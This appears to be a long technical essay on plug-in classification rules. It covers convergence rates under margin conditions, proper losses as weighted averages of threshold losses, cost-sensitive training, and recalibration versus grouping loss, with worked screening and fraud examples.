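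Suppose the posterior is a composition of simple functions, each of which either takes a maximum or depends smoothly on at most m inputs. For β = 2 and m = 2, the best exponent for decisions is 1/3 with no margin condition and 1/2 with α = 1, and it approaches 1 as α grows. For the logarithmic loss, it stays at 1/2. The best action changes only at the threshold, so it is easier to learn when fewer cases lie near the threshold. The logarithmic loss depends on the exact probability everywhere, including regions where no plausible error would change the action. The main exception is a problem without noise, where every posterior is 0 or 1 and the excess risks for decisions and for the logarithmic loss can both fall at nearly 1/n.

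### Neural networks and unequal costs

In Zhang and colleagues' rates, m takes the place of the number of features, which may help explain why neural networks work well on images and other inputs with thousands of features. The networks in their theorems are trained with the hinge loss, which targets the decision instead of the probability, so they are not plug-in rules. With the logarithmic loss and no margin condition, the guaranteed exponent in the same example is 1/4, compared with 1/3 for the hinge loss. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that learning exact probabilities wastes data. The comparison suggests this but doesn't prove it, because 1/4 comes from a general inequality between the two kinds of excess risk, and the networks may do better than it guarantees.

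*Super-fast rates of convergence for Neural Networks Classifiers* (Tepakbong, Zhou and Zhou, 2025) studies networks trained with squared loss. Their output estimates a rescaled posterior, so they are plug-in rules. With a gap around the threshold, the exponent of the convergence rate can be arbitrarily large if the posterior is smooth enough. Under the ordinary margin condition, the paper's rates are slower than the optimal rate. The theorems assume that training finds a global minimum of the penalised loss and that the weights of the best solutions stay bounded as the sample size grows. For ReLU networks, they also need an assumption about approximating the posterior, described in the paper as "highly non-standard". For sigmoid and tanh activations, ordinary smoothness is enough.

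Most of this work assumes that every error has the same loss. Reeve and Brown (2018), in *Minimax rates for cost-sensitive learning on manifolds with approximate nearest neighbours*, extend Audibert and Tsybakov's result to any loss table in which the right label always has a lower loss than a wrong one. Their margin condition limits the share of cases in which the best and next-best actions have nearly equal conditional risk. With two classes, these risks differ by (F + M) |η − t*|, so their condition is the one above with a different constant. They also assume that the data lie on a smooth surface within the feature space, and show that the best rate depends on the surface's dimension.

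For some performance measures, the best threshold depends on the unknown distribution. *Optimal rates for F-score binary classification* (2019) studies the F-score, which combines the share of class 1 cases found with the share of class 1 predictions that are correct. Its method estimates both the posterior and the optimal threshold, and its margin condition applies at that threshold. *Binary Classification with Karmic, Threshold-Quasi-Concave Metrics* (2018) gives explicit plug-in rates for a wider family of measures under a similar condition.

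### Limits in practice

Nobody using a plug-in rule knows α, because it describes how the true posteriors behave in ever narrower bands around the threshold. The posteriors are unobservable, and any dataset has few cases in such bands. A histogram of the estimates is a poor substitute. For example, the model that gives everyone in the screening programme the base rate of 0.14 leaves an empty band of 0.04 around the threshold, whatever the true posteriors are. Audibert and Tsybakov's main estimator doesn't need α as an input, so it benefits from a favourable margin automatically, but its user can't calculate by how much.

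The margin also depends on the costs. In the screening programme, equal costs would widen the gap between the threshold and the nearest group from 0.05 to 0.20. If a miss were 5.25 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold would be 0.16, only 0.01 from group B. Zhang and colleagues note that in many image classification problems most posteriors are very close to 0 or 1, which is ideal for a threshold of 0.5. But if a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 0.01, and many of the posteriors near 0 may be close to it.

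Finally, a given degree of smoothness helps less as the number of features grows. The table uses Audibert and Tsybakov's rate with β = 2 and α = 1, again ignoring constants.

| Features | Exponent | Increase in data needed to halve the excess risk |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.67 | 2.8 times |
| 10 | 0.29 | 11 times |
| 20 | 0.17 | 64 times |
| 100 | 0.04 | 67 million times |

To keep an exponent of 2/3 with 100 features and α = 1, β would have to be 100. If the data have the structure of Reeve and Brown's surface or Zhang and colleagues' composed functions, a smaller number replaces the number of features, so β can be smaller.

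## Choosing the loss to train with

The bounds so far depend on the error in the estimated posterior, which training cannot minimise directly because the true posterior is unknown. The training data contain only features and classes, so a training algorithm instead minimises the average of a loss that compares each estimate with the observed class. The choice of loss determines whether a low average implies accurate probabilities, and which errors remain when the model is too simple to avoid them all.

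### Proper losses

Write ℓ(y, p) for the loss of giving class 1 the probability p when the true class is y. For a case with posterior η, the expected loss is

η ℓ(1, p) + (1 − η) ℓ(0, p).

The loss is proper if, for every η, the estimate p = η minimizes the expected loss. It is strictly proper if p = η is always the only minimizer.

Squared error, (y − p)², whose average forecasters call the Brier score, is strictly proper. Its expected value is η(1 − p)² + (1 − η)p², which rearranges to η(1 − η) + (p − η)². The first term does not depend on p, so the excess loss is (p − η)².

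The logarithmic loss, or log loss for short, is −ln p for class 1 and −ln(1 − p) for class 0. Most neural network classifiers train with it, under the name cross-entropy. Its excess is

η ln(η / p) + (1 − η) ln((1 − η) / (1 − p)),

the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero only at p = η.

Some natural-looking losses, such as absolute error, are not proper. The expected absolute error is η(1 − p) + (1 − η)p, which is lowest at p = 0 for any η below 0.5. A model that minimised it would give a probability of zero to people whose true risk is 30 percent.

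The loss of a decision at a single threshold is proper but not strictly proper. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) explains that this loss depends only on which side of the threshold the estimate falls. At a threshold of 0.1, estimates of 0.15 and 0.95 lead to the same action and have the same loss, so minimising the loss favours neither estimate.

### A proper loss as an average over thresholds

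These single-threshold losses are the building blocks of all the others. For a threshold t, scale the costs so that a false alarm costs t and a miss costs 1 − t. Let ℓ_t(y, p) be the loss of the plug-in decision: t if the class is 0 and p ≥ t, 1 − t if the class is 1 and p < t, and zero otherwise. Under mild conditions, every two-class proper loss is a weighted average of these, apart from terms that don't depend on the estimate:

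ℓ(y, p) = ∫₀¹ ℓ_t(y, p) w(t) dt,

where the weights w(t) are non-negative and need not add up to 1. *Information, Divergence and Risk for Binary Experiments* (2009) traces this result to work by Shuford and colleagues in 1966 and a generalisation by Schervish in 1989.

Squared error has constant weight, w(t) = 2. If the class is 0, the estimate p causes a false alarm at every threshold up to p, so the loss is the integral of 2t from 0 to p, which is p². If the class is 1, it causes a miss at every threshold above p, so the loss is the integral of 2(1 − t) from p to 1, which is (1 − p)².

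For log loss the weight is 1/(t(1 − t)). When the true class is 1, the factor 1 − t cancels, and the integral of 1/t from p to 1 is −ln p. The weight is 4 at a threshold of 0.5, about 11 at the screening programme's threshold of 0.1, and about 101 at 0.01. The weight is spread evenly over the logarithm of the cost ratio F/M, so thresholds for cost ratios between 1 and 2 get the same total weight as those between 10 and 20.

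*Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) points out that log loss and squared error can rank two models differently. Log loss gives more weight than squared error does to decisions in which one error is far worse than the other. Its weights have an infinite total, and the loss itself is infinite when a model gives zero probability to something that then happens, while squared error is at most 1.

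### From training loss to probability error

The average over thresholds also shows how the excess training loss relates to the error in the posterior. By the excess-risk identity, with F + M = 1, an estimate η̂ adds |η − t| to the expected loss of the decision at threshold t if t lies between η and η̂, and adds nothing otherwise. The excess training loss is the weighted total of these amounts:

excess = ∫ |η − t| w(t) dt, over the thresholds between η and η̂.

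With w = 2 this is (η̂ − η)², as before. The log-loss weight is never below 4, so the excess log loss is at least 2(η̂ − η)². Kotłowski and Dembczyński obtain the same constant from the curvature of the entropy. In the two-class case the L1 error is 2|η̂ − η|, and so

L1 error ≤ √(2 × excess log loss).

The inequality also holds for any number of classes, where it is known as Pinsker's inequality, and for population averages. If the average excess log loss is 0.005 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), the mean L1 error is at most √0.01 = 0.1. With two classes, this means the estimated probability is off by at most 0.05 on average. For squared error, the corresponding bound on the mean L1 error is twice the square root of the excess.

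Multiplying the bound on L1 error by half the largest spread in the loss table then gives a bound on excess risk, but this bound can be very loose. The screening model has an average excess log loss of 0.028 nats, so its mean L1 error is at most 0.24. The actual error is 0.13. Half the largest spread is 5, so the model's excess risk is at most about 1.19. That is about eight times the actual excess risk of 0.15 and barely below the maximum of 1.20. To guarantee an excess risk of at most 0.15 this way, the programme would need an excess log loss of 0.00045 nats, about 60 times smaller.

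The programme can measure the model's average log loss, which is 0.321, but not its excess log loss. Calculating the excess requires the average log loss of the true probabilities, which is 0.292 here but is unknown without the posterior. The difference in average log loss between two models equals the difference in their excess, so the programme can still rank models, but it can't tell how far the better one is from the true probabilities.

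Bao and Takatsu study how much a different loss could improve this bound. They prove that such a bound exists only if the loss is strictly proper. Otherwise, some wrong estimate has zero excess loss, so a small excess does not guarantee a small error. They also prove that for a broad class of strictly proper losses, including log loss and squared error, the L1 error cannot fall faster than the square root of the excess.

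In the two-class formula, halving a small error halves both the range of thresholds at which it changes a decision and the average loss from those changes, so the excess falls to about a quarter. A loss can avoid this at a given posterior only if its weight grows without limit at nearby thresholds, and no weighting can do that at every posterior. Switching to another smooth, strictly proper loss can therefore improve the constant but not, in general, the rate.

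### Estimating first, or training for one decision

Researchers have long disagreed about whether to train with a proper loss and apply the loss table afterwards, or to build the table into the training loss. The main argument for estimating probabilities first is that a single training run serves users with different loss tables. This approach is also consistent if the model can represent the posterior, meaning that the plug-in rule approaches the Bayes rule for every loss table as the data grow.

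The argument against plug-in rules is that real models often can't represent the posterior exactly, so a simple model trained to estimate every probability may use its limited capacity on distinctions that don't affect the decision. The statistician Vladimir Vapnik advised against solving a more general problem as a step towards the one at hand, and Nowak remarked that plug-in rules do this.

Suppose an online shop reviews suspicious orders, half of which are fraudulent. Cancelling a genuine order costs 9, because the shop may lose a good customer, and shipping a fraudulent one costs 1. With fraud as class 1, the threshold for cancelling is 9 / (9 + 1) = 0.9. The shop's model can divide the orders into only two groups, and it gives each group its true frequency of fraud. It can choose between two ways of dividing them:

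- Split A puts half the orders in a group with a fraud probability of 0.2 and half in a group at 0.8.
- Split B puts 10 percent of the orders in a group at 0.95 and 90 percent in a group at 0.45.

Under split A, neither group's fraud probability reaches 0.9, so the shop ships everything and pays 1 for each fraudulent order, an average of 0.50 per order. Under split B, it cancels the orders in the group at 0.95, at an expected cost of 9 × 0.05 = 0.45 each, and ships the rest, also at an expected cost of 0.45 each, so the average is 0.45.

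| Average per order | Split A | Split B |
|---|---|---|
| Log loss | 0.500 | 0.639 |
| Squared error | 0.160 | 0.228 |
| Log loss, weighted by cost | 1.26 | 1.48 |
| Hinge loss, weighted by cost | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Decision cost | 0.50 | 0.45 |

Training with log loss or squared error selects split A, which is worse for the shop. No later adjustment to the probabilities can fix this, because they are already calibrated. Lowering the threshold so that the shop cancels orders in the group at 0.8 would raise the cost per order in that group from 0.80 to 9 × 0.2 = 1.80.

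The average over thresholds explains the result. Split A gives lower expected loss at thresholds between 0.2 and about 0.76, split B gives lower expected loss from there to 0.95, and the two are equal elsewhere. Split A's range is wider and its advantages are larger, and log loss and squared error both count that range even though the shop will never use a threshold in it.

A common way to include the costs is to multiply the log loss of each case by the cost of misclassifying it, here 9 for genuine orders and 1 for fraudulent ones. This still selects split A, because the weighted loss is still an average over many thresholds. With the hinge loss, the model instead gives each case a score s, where a positive score means "cancel", and the loss is max(0, 1 − s) for fraudulent orders and max(0, 1 + s) for genuine ones. After weighting by cost, the best score for each group is 1 or −1, and the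 loss at that score is exactly twice the decision cost. The weighted hinge loss therefore ranks the two splits correctly, but its scores don't give the probability of fraud.

A slightly larger model would remove the conflict. Suppose that all the orders at 0.95 belong to split A's high-risk half. A model that used both splits would then put 10 percent of orders at 0.95, 40 percent at about 0.76, and 50 percent at 0.2. Its decision cost would be 0.45 and its log loss 0.489, both lower than for either split alone. Compared with split A, however, log loss would fall by only 2 percent, while the decision cost would fall by 10 percent. A training procedure that ignores small improvements in log loss could therefore stop before finding the larger model.

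There are also losses between the two extremes. A shop that knows only that its threshold lies between 0.8 and 0.95 could use a proper loss that puts weight only on those thresholds, and this would select split B. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) shows that such a loss is easy to compute by clipping the estimates to the range, taking the ordinary squared error or log loss, and subtracting a term that doesn't depend on the model. *Weighted Brier Score* (2024) instead varies the weight smoothly across thresholds. Both papers propose these losses for evaluating models. In training, the clipped loss is flat outside the range, so gradient methods get no signal from an estimate that is far on the wrong side.

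### What happens with real models

Finocchiaro, Shah and Tambe (2025), in *Contrasting Cost-Agnostic and Cost-Sensitive Losses under Limited Model Capacity via H-Consistency*, prove that the conflict can arise for linear models too. In their example, the posterior depends on the ratio of two features, so cases with the same posterior lie on a straight line through the origin, whose slope depends on the posterior. A linear model could draw the best boundary for any pair of costs. But if it is trained with log loss, its lines of equal predicted probability are all parallel. Changing the threshold shifts the boundary without tilting it, so no threshold gives the right decisions when the costs are unequal.

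They compare this with embedding losses, piecewise linear losses built from the loss table. The weighted hinge loss is the two-class case. If some model in the class makes the best possible decisions, and a technical condition holds, minimising an embedding loss leads to those decisions. Weighted log loss has no such guarantee, as in the shop's case.

They also trained linear models on 500 cases from each of several datasets and averaged the results over 100 random seeds. The table gives the average decision cost.

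| Task | Log loss | Log loss, then threshold search | Weighted log loss | Embedding loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Their two-feature example | 0.412 | 0.395 | 0.364 | 0.353 |
| German credit | 0.796 | 0.685 | 0.627 | 0.625 |
| Student performance, 3 classes | 0.785 | 0.841 | 0.782 | 0.792 |
| Diabetes, 3 classes | 0.726 | 0.741 | 0.746 | 0.716 |

The standard errors are between 0.008 and 0.022 in the first three rows and between 0.031 and 0.037 in the last. On the two-class tasks, building the costs into the loss clearly helped. On the three-class tasks, the differences between plain log loss and the two cost-sensitive losses are well within the noise, so the paper's statement that cost-sensitive losses "consistently outperform" the alternatives is too strong.

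The threshold search may also account for part of the gap. It made the results worse on both three-class tasks, and a plug-in rule doesn't need one, since the costs already determine the threshold. When Finocchiaro and colleagues replaced the linear model with a four-layer neural network, the advantage of embedding losses shrank, as one would expect if the linear model's limited capacity had caused it. Specialising also reduced accuracy on the German credit data, from 69 percent with log loss to 58 percent with the embedding loss, which would matter to anyone who later wanted to use the model with equal costs.

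Larger models can still benefit from training with a decision-based loss. *From Prediction to Decision* (2026) fine-tunes a transformer to screen card payments, using a loss that weights each decision in proportion to the money at stake. On all ten random seeds, this produced better decisions than every recalibration method tested. The fine-tuning improved the ranking of cases, which the usual kind of recalibration leaves unchanged. The area under the precision–recall curve, which measures how well a model ranks fraud above legitimate payments, rose from 0.690 to 0.738. The study had begun with two other tasks, predicting which customers would leave and which loans would default, but dropped both after finding that thresholding the ordinary estimates was already close to optimal.

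Kang and Mussmann (2026), in *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation*, tested four ways of training with costs that vary from case to case, and none consistently improved on ordinary log loss on their text, image and health data. The four methods were weighting the training loss by cost, sampling costly cases more often, training only on the costliest cases, and predicting the signed cost directly. The costs came from human votes, confidence ratings or the distance of a measurement from a cutoff, so a mistake on a clear case had a higher cost than one on a borderline case.

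Ordinary training had left little room for improvement. On a set of online comments, for example, one model misclassified 5.3 percent of cases but incurred only 1.8 percent of the total possible cost, since most of its mistakes were on comments the human raters disagreed on. Kang and Mussmann also cite Byrd and Lipton, who found that weighting has less and less effect as a large network trains, if the network can separate the classes in its training data. Kang and Mussmann's costs are a milder test than the shop's, because they are low for borderline errors and not much higher for one type of error than for the other.

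The case for training on the decision is therefore strongest when the model is small, the costs are very unequal and the loss table will not change. Otherwise, log loss followed by the plug-in rule is a reasonable default. Comparing its decision cost on held-out data with that of a model trained on a cost-sensitive loss would show whether the shop's problem has arisen.

### Smooth losses with linear bounds

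Another advantage of the hinge loss over log loss is that, with equal costs, the excess error rate is at most the excess hinge loss, with no square root. But the hinge loss has a corner, which slows optimisation. After T steps, the standard guarantee for the remaining training error is proportional to 1/√T, compared with 1/T for a smooth convex loss. Many researchers believed that no smooth convex loss could have a linear bound on the excess error rate.

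In *Establishing Linear Surrogate Regret Bounds for Convex Smooth Losses*, Cao, Bao and colleagues (2025) show that a convex smooth training loss can give a linear bound on excess decision risk for any loss table with finitely many classes and actions. They add the table's Bayes conditional risk to a standard measure of uncertainty, such as entropy, and derive the training loss from the sum. The excess risk of the resulting decisions is at most the excess training loss times the number of actions, and often a much smaller constant is enough. For example, a task with ten yes-or-no labels has 1,024 possible actions, but the constant is only 11 when the loss counts wrong labels. The same model also yields consistent probability estimates. These results are compatible with the square-root limit, which applies to the L1 error and not to the excess risk of a particular decision.

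*Linear-Core Surrogates* (Mohri and Zhong, 2026) gives explicit formulas for similar losses. In the two-class case with equal costs, the loss is a straight line for scores between −1 and 1 and curves smoothly outside that range. When η is above 0.5 and the score is zero or less, the decision is wrong, and raising the score to 1 would lower the expected training loss by at least 2η − 1, which is the excess error rate of the wrong decision. So the excess error rate can't be larger than the excess training loss. An excess training loss of 0.005 guarantees an error rate within 0.005 of the minimum, whereas the same excess in log loss guarantees only that it is within 0.1. This comparison somewhat overstates the new loss's advantage, since an excess of 0.005 may be harder to reach with one loss than with the other. In an experiment on small photographs with deliberately corrupted labels, the new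 loss outperformed log loss by 2.6 percent.

A linear bound does not solve the problem of limited capacity. Cao and colleagues assume that the model can produce any function of the features. Mohri and Zhong allow some restrictions, but their bound then includes an extra term that training can't reduce. In the shop's case, under Cao and colleagues' construction, each group's lowest training loss is its entropy plus its decision cost. The totals are 1.00 for split A and 1.09 for split B, so training still selects split A. Multiplying both costs by 3 wouldn't change any decision, but the totals would become 2.00 and 1.99, and training would select split B.

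## What recalibration can and cannot repair

The user of a trained model can often improve its decisions without retraining it. The easiest way is recalibration, which replaces each estimate p with an estimate of c(p), the true frequency among cases with estimate p. This corrects estimates that are too high or too low on average, but it can't separate cases that share an estimate and have different true probabilities. Perez-Lebel and colleagues divide the excess risk into a part that recalibration could remove and a part that would need a repair that uses the features.

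### Miscalibration and grouping

Take all the cases with estimate p, and a rule that sees only this estimate. The rule has to treat these cases alike. As before, the conditional risk of action 1 minus that of action 0 is (F + M)(t* − η) for a case with posterior η. Averaging over the cases turns η into c(p), so the difference for the whole group is

(F + M)(t* − c(p)).

Action 1 is at least as good for the group exactly when c(p) ≥ t*. Since this holds at every p, applying the threshold t* to the recalibrated estimate is the best rule that uses the estimate alone. Call this rule h_c. The excess risk of the plug-in rule then splits into two parts, neither of which can be negative:

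R(ĥ) − R(h*) = [R(ĥ) − R(h_c)] + [R(h_c) − R(h*)].

The first bracket is the risk added by miscalibration, and perfect recalibration removes it. The second is the risk added by giving unlike cases the same estimate, and no function of the estimate can reduce it.

Suppose a model in the screening programme, where t* is 0.1 and F + M is 10, estimates a probability of 0.08 for everyone in a set of people. Half of them have a true probability of 0.02 and half 0.22. The plug-in rule recalls no one, which is wrong for the people at 0.22 and adds 10 × 0.12 = 1.20 to the expected loss for each of them, or 0.60 on average over the set. The true frequency in the set is 0.12, so after recalibration the programme recalls everyone. This is wrong for the people at 0.02 and adds 10 × 0.08 = 0.80 for each of them, or 0.40 on average. Miscalibration therefore accounts for 0.20 of the original 0.60, and grouping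 for the remaining 0.40.

### Recalibrating or moving the threshold

Among cases with estimate p, the part due to miscalibration is

(F + M) |c(p) − t*| if p and c(p) lie on opposite sides of t*, and zero otherwise.

In the example this is 10 × 0.02 = 0.20. The formula is the excess-risk identity with c(p) in place of the posterior, and it is more useful in practice because we can estimate c(p) from labelled data.

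A miscalibrated model may avoid this loss at some thresholds, but not at every one. If c(p) differs from p, a threshold halfway between them leads to the wrong decision for the group.

The original screening model gives each of its four groups a different estimate, so its excess risk of 0.15 comes entirely from miscalibration. Either recalibration or a different threshold would remove it. The model's calibration curve rises from 0.02 at an estimate of 0.05 to 0.15 at 0.08, and stays above 0.1 at higher estimates. Recalling everyone with a raw estimate of at least 0.08 therefore gives the Bayes decision in all four groups. Whenever the calibration curve c(p) never decreases, the lowest estimate at which it reaches t* can serve as the new threshold. Elkan recommended finding such a threshold empirically for naive Bayes classifiers, whose estimates are usually too extreme but tend to rank cases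 correctly.

Moving the threshold instead of recalibrating doesn't reduce the data needed, because finding the right threshold requires knowing the calibration curve near t*. The threshold also has to be adjusted again for each loss table. If the curve decreases anywhere, one threshold may not be enough. For example, if the frequencies at estimates of 0.05 and 0.08 were swapped, the programme should recall the people with estimates of 0.05 and send home those with estimates of 0.08, which recalibration could achieve but a single threshold could not.

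### Bounds on the cost of grouping

The grouping loss at p is the variance of the posterior among cases with that estimate:

GL(p) = Var(η(X) | η̂(X) = p).

In the example, every posterior is 0.1 away from the mean of 0.12, so the grouping loss is 0.01. The variance doesn't determine the excess risk, which depends on how many posteriors lie across the threshold from c(p), and how far across. But it does limit the excess risk from both sides. With D = |c(p) − t*|, the part due to grouping is at most

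½ (F + M) (√(GL(p) + D²) − D).

To see why, suppose that c(p) ≥ t*. The recalibrated rule takes action 1, and its extra expected loss is (F + M)(t* − η) where η < t* and zero elsewhere. The shortfall max(t* − η, 0) equals (|η − t*| + t* − η)/2, so its average over the group is (E|η − t*| − D)/2. The bound follows because the mean distance E|η − t*| is at most the root-mean-square distance, √(GL(p) + D²). The case c(p) < t* is symmetric.

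The lower bound is

(F + M) × max(0, GL(p) − V(p)),

where V(p) is (1 − c(p))(c(p) − t*) if c(p) ≥ t*, and c(p)(t* − c(p)) otherwise. V(p) is the largest variance that posteriors with mean c(p) can have while all of them stay on the same side of the threshold as the mean. A larger variance forces some of them across.

In the example, D is 0.02 and the upper bound is 5 × (√0.0104 − 0.02) = 0.41, barely above the true 0.40. The lower bound is zero because V(p) is 0.88 × 0.02 = 0.0176, which is more than the grouping loss. A different population could attain this lower bound. If about 56 percent had a true probability of 0.10, 43 percent had 0.12 and just over 1 percent were certain to be ill, the frequency would again be 0.12 and the grouping loss 0.01, but recalling everyone would be optimal. Perez-Lebel and colleagues use the midpoint of the two bounds as a working estimate, which here is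 about 0.20, half the true amount.

Grouping does the most harm when the recalibrated estimate c(p) is close to the threshold. With a grouping loss of 0.01 and c(p) exactly at the threshold of 0.1, the excess risk is at least 0.10 and may reach 0.50. With the same grouping loss and c(p) at 0.5, it is at most 0.06. The excess risk from miscalibration instead grows with the distance between c(p) and the threshold.

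In an example from *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (2026), a calibrated model gives every case a probability of 0.5, while the true probabilities are 0.9 for half the cases and 0.1 for the rest. If false positives and false negatives each have a loss of 1, any rule based on the model's estimates has an excess risk of 0.40, which equals the upper bound.

### Estimating the grouping loss

The variance of an unobservable posterior might seem impossible to measure. But if some feature divides cases with the same estimate into regions where class 1 is more and less common, the frequencies in those regions reveal part of the variance. Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022), in *Beyond calibration*, turn this idea into a procedure:

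1. Sort labelled cases into about 15 bins by estimated probability.
2. Using half of the cases, fit a decision tree in each bin that splits the feature space into regions with different frequencies of class 1.
3. Using the other half, measure the frequency in each region and compute the variance of these frequencies within each bin.
4. Subtract the variance that comes from sampling noise, and the variance that comes from the slope of the calibration curve across the width of the bin.

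The result is a lower bound on the grouping loss, because posteriors can also vary within a region. In the example, splitting on a feature that separated the two kinds of people perfectly would recover the whole grouping loss of 0.01. If the tree instead puts three-quarters of the low-risk people in one region and three-quarters of the high-risk people in the other, the frequencies are 0.07 and 0.17, and their variance is 0.0025, a quarter of the total. The noise correction matters at this scale, because the observed frequencies in two regions with 50 cases each and the same true frequency of 0.12 would have a variance of about 0.001 on average by chance.

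The 2022 paper applied the procedure to 15 pre-trained image classifiers. It found little or no grouping loss on the ordinary photographs of ImageNet, but a substantial amount for most of the networks on ImageNet-R, which depicts the same kinds of object in forms such as paintings, toys or origami. Isotonic recalibration did not remove this loss. After recalibration, one network, ConvNeXt, was calibrated on average but still overconfident in one part of the feature space and underconfident in another. A language model fine-tuned to sort questions by topic showed no sign of grouping loss on the five topics used for fine-tuning, but a clear sign on five new ones. These results suggest checking for grouping loss above all when a model is used on data unlike its training data. A low estimate doesn't prove that a model has no grouping loss, since the tree may have missed the split that matters.

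### Predicting which repair will help

In their 2025 experiments, Perez-Lebel and colleagues tested whether the two parts predict the gains from real repairs. They ran 6 pre-trained models on 14 hate-speech detection datasets, with 11 decision thresholds from 0.01 to 0.99. They then applied 9 post-training methods: five recalibration methods, fine-tuning, stacking with random forests, stacking with boosted trees, and calibration within regions of the feature space.

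The table gives the squared correlation, r², between the estimated and the actual gain. An r² of 1 would mean that the points lie exactly on a straight line.

| Gain in decision quality | Predictor | r² | r² of standard measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isotonic regression over the original model | Miscalibration part | 0.88 | Very low |
| Other post-training over isotonic regression | Grouping part | About 0.5 | At most 0.1 |
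| Fine-tuning over the original model | Sum of both parts | 0.83 | At most 0.2 |

The standard measures included the expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between estimates and frequencies, and three other measures of miscalibration. All of them were poor predictors even of the gain from recalibration. An average over all estimates is a poor guide to whether c(p) and p fall on opposite sides of a particular threshold.

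The comparison somewhat favours the new estimates. A model's calibration error on a dataset is the same at all 11 thresholds, so it can't account for differences in gain between thresholds. The loss tables also differed in scale. The paper defines them so that F + M equals 1/t*, which runs from about 1 to 100. The estimated and actual gains both grow with this sum, which may raise the correlations. Still, anyone choosing a repair for a known loss table also knows the threshold and has good reason to use it.

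Isotonic regression improved decisions more than the other four recalibration methods and was at least ten times as fast. Fine-tuning and stacking gained more than any form of recalibration, but stacked boosted trees took about ten million times as much computing time as isotonic regression. Perez-Lebel and colleagues therefore suggest estimating how much miscalibration and grouping each add to decision risk before choosing a repair. If miscalibration dominates, recalibration is the suitable repair. If grouping dominates, the choice depends on whether the likely gain from a larger repair justifies the resources it requires and the risk of putting a changed model into service. If both parts are small and the decisions are still too poor, only more informative features can help.

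### Three ways to recalibrate

Each of the standard methods estimates the calibration curve from labelled cases that the model did not train on.

**Platt scaling** fits a smooth curve with two parameters. It converts the estimate to log odds, s = ln(p / (1 − p)), and uses logistic regression to find the a and b for which a·s + b best predicts the class. Converting a·s + b back to a probability gives the new estimate. A slope a below 1 means that the original estimates were too extreme, and the intercept b moves all of them up or down. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) reports a slope of 0.25 and an intercept of −0.45 for one group of a model's answers, which turn a confidence of 0.95 into 0.57.

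Fitting two parameters takes little data, but the true curve may have a different shape. In the screening programme, the model's estimate is too high for group A and too low for the adjacent group B. The best fit has a slope of about 0.74 and an intercept of about −0.65, which raises group A's estimate from 0.05 to 0.06 and leaves group B's at 0.08. The programme would still send group B home, no matter how many cases it used for the fit. When the fitted curve has the wrong shape, the new estimates still differ from the observed frequencies in some bins.

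**Isotonic regression** assumes only that the curve never decreases. It sorts the cases by estimate and starts from their outcomes, 0 or 1. Wherever a value is lower than the one before it, the method replaces both with their average, and it repeats this until the values never decrease. Outcomes of 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1 become 0, ⅓, ⅓, ⅓, 1, 1. With enough data this would repair the screening model completely.

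Isotonic regression overfits when there is little data, as the zeros and ones in that small example suggest. The documentation for scikit-learn, a widely used software library, advises against it when there are far fewer than 1,000 cases. Warning signs are estimates of exactly 0 or 1, and long flat stretches where many different estimates are mapped to the same value. *Calibration in Context* (2026) interpolates between the steps so that different estimates stay different.

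**Histogram binning** sorts cases into bins by their estimated probability of class 1 and replaces each estimate with the frequency of class 1 in its bin. Zadrozny and Elkan, in *Obtaining Calibrated Probability Estimates from Decision Trees and Naive Bayesian Classifiers*, found that it greatly improved naive Bayes estimates. It can follow a calibration curve that falls as well as rises. Gupta and Ramdas (2021), in *Distribution-free calibration guarantees for histogram binning without sample splitting*, prove calibration guarantees for it that hold for any distribution of the data.

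The bins are hard to choose. With ten bins of equal width, groups A and B of the screening programme both fall in the lowest one. Their combined frequency is 0.069, so the programme would send both groups home and the excess risk would stay at 0.15. The new estimates would be calibrated, but the excess risk would now come from grouping A with B. Narrower bins avoid this but hold fewer cases. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* requires at least ten per bin, which is far too few near a threshold. A bin needs about 1,000 cases to estimate a frequency of 0.12 with a standard error of 0.01, which is half the distance from that frequency to a threshold of 0.1.

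*CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) compared dozens of recalibration methods in nearly 2,000 experiments on tabular data and images. Methods that fit smooth curves did best. For two classes, the top three were Platt scaling on log odds and two similar methods with slightly different curves. Binning often made the estimates worse, and plain isotonic regression did worse than a version that joins its steps with straight lines. On the older tabular models, no method consistently improved the original estimates.

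Isotonic regression's success on hate speech seems to contradict this, but Perez-Lebel and colleagues measured the value of decisions, while Berta and colleagues ranked methods by squared error. The hate-speech study also used scikit-learn's version of Platt scaling, which is applied to the probabilities instead of their log odds. In *CalArena* that version did badly, and it made the older tabular models' estimates worse. The hate-speech study didn't include the other smooth methods that did well in *CalArena*, so its results are weak evidence that isotonic regression is the best choice in general.

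Berta and colleagues recommend checking a recalibration by comparing a proper loss, such as squared error, on new cases before and after it. Recalibration can't reduce the grouping loss, so any real fall in squared error comes from better calibration. A rise means the method has overfitted or given unlike cases the same estimate. The ECE alone would miss the second problem, because replacing every estimate with the base rate brings the ECE close to zero. For a single known loss table, the most direct check is the average loss of the decisions on new cases.

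### Repairs that use the features

Calibration within regions extends histogram binning. Perez-Lebel and colleagues divide the estimates into 15 bins, reuse the trees that measure the grouping loss to split each bin into at most five regions of the feature space, and replace each estimate with the observed class frequency in its region. To limit overfitting, they do this only in bins where the estimated loss from grouping exceeds 0.02, and use isotonic regression elsewhere.

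Even a crude split can substantially reduce excess risk. In the example with true probabilities of 0.02 and 0.22, the imperfect tree produced regions with frequencies of 0.07 and 0.17. The programme would send people in the first region home and recall those in the second. A quarter of the people in each region would get the wrong decision, but the average excess risk would fall from 0.40 to 0.25, even though the tree captured only a quarter of the grouping loss.

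With unlimited data, a finer division never makes decisions worse, but with real data, some regions may have too few cases to estimate their frequencies reliably. Splitting each of 15 bins into five regions, for example, raises the number of frequencies to estimate from 15 to 75. *Distribution-free binary classification* (2020) proves a calibration guarantee for any fixed division of the feature space, but the guarantee weakens as the number of cases in the smallest region falls. Overfitting shows up as marked changes in the same regions' frequencies on new data.

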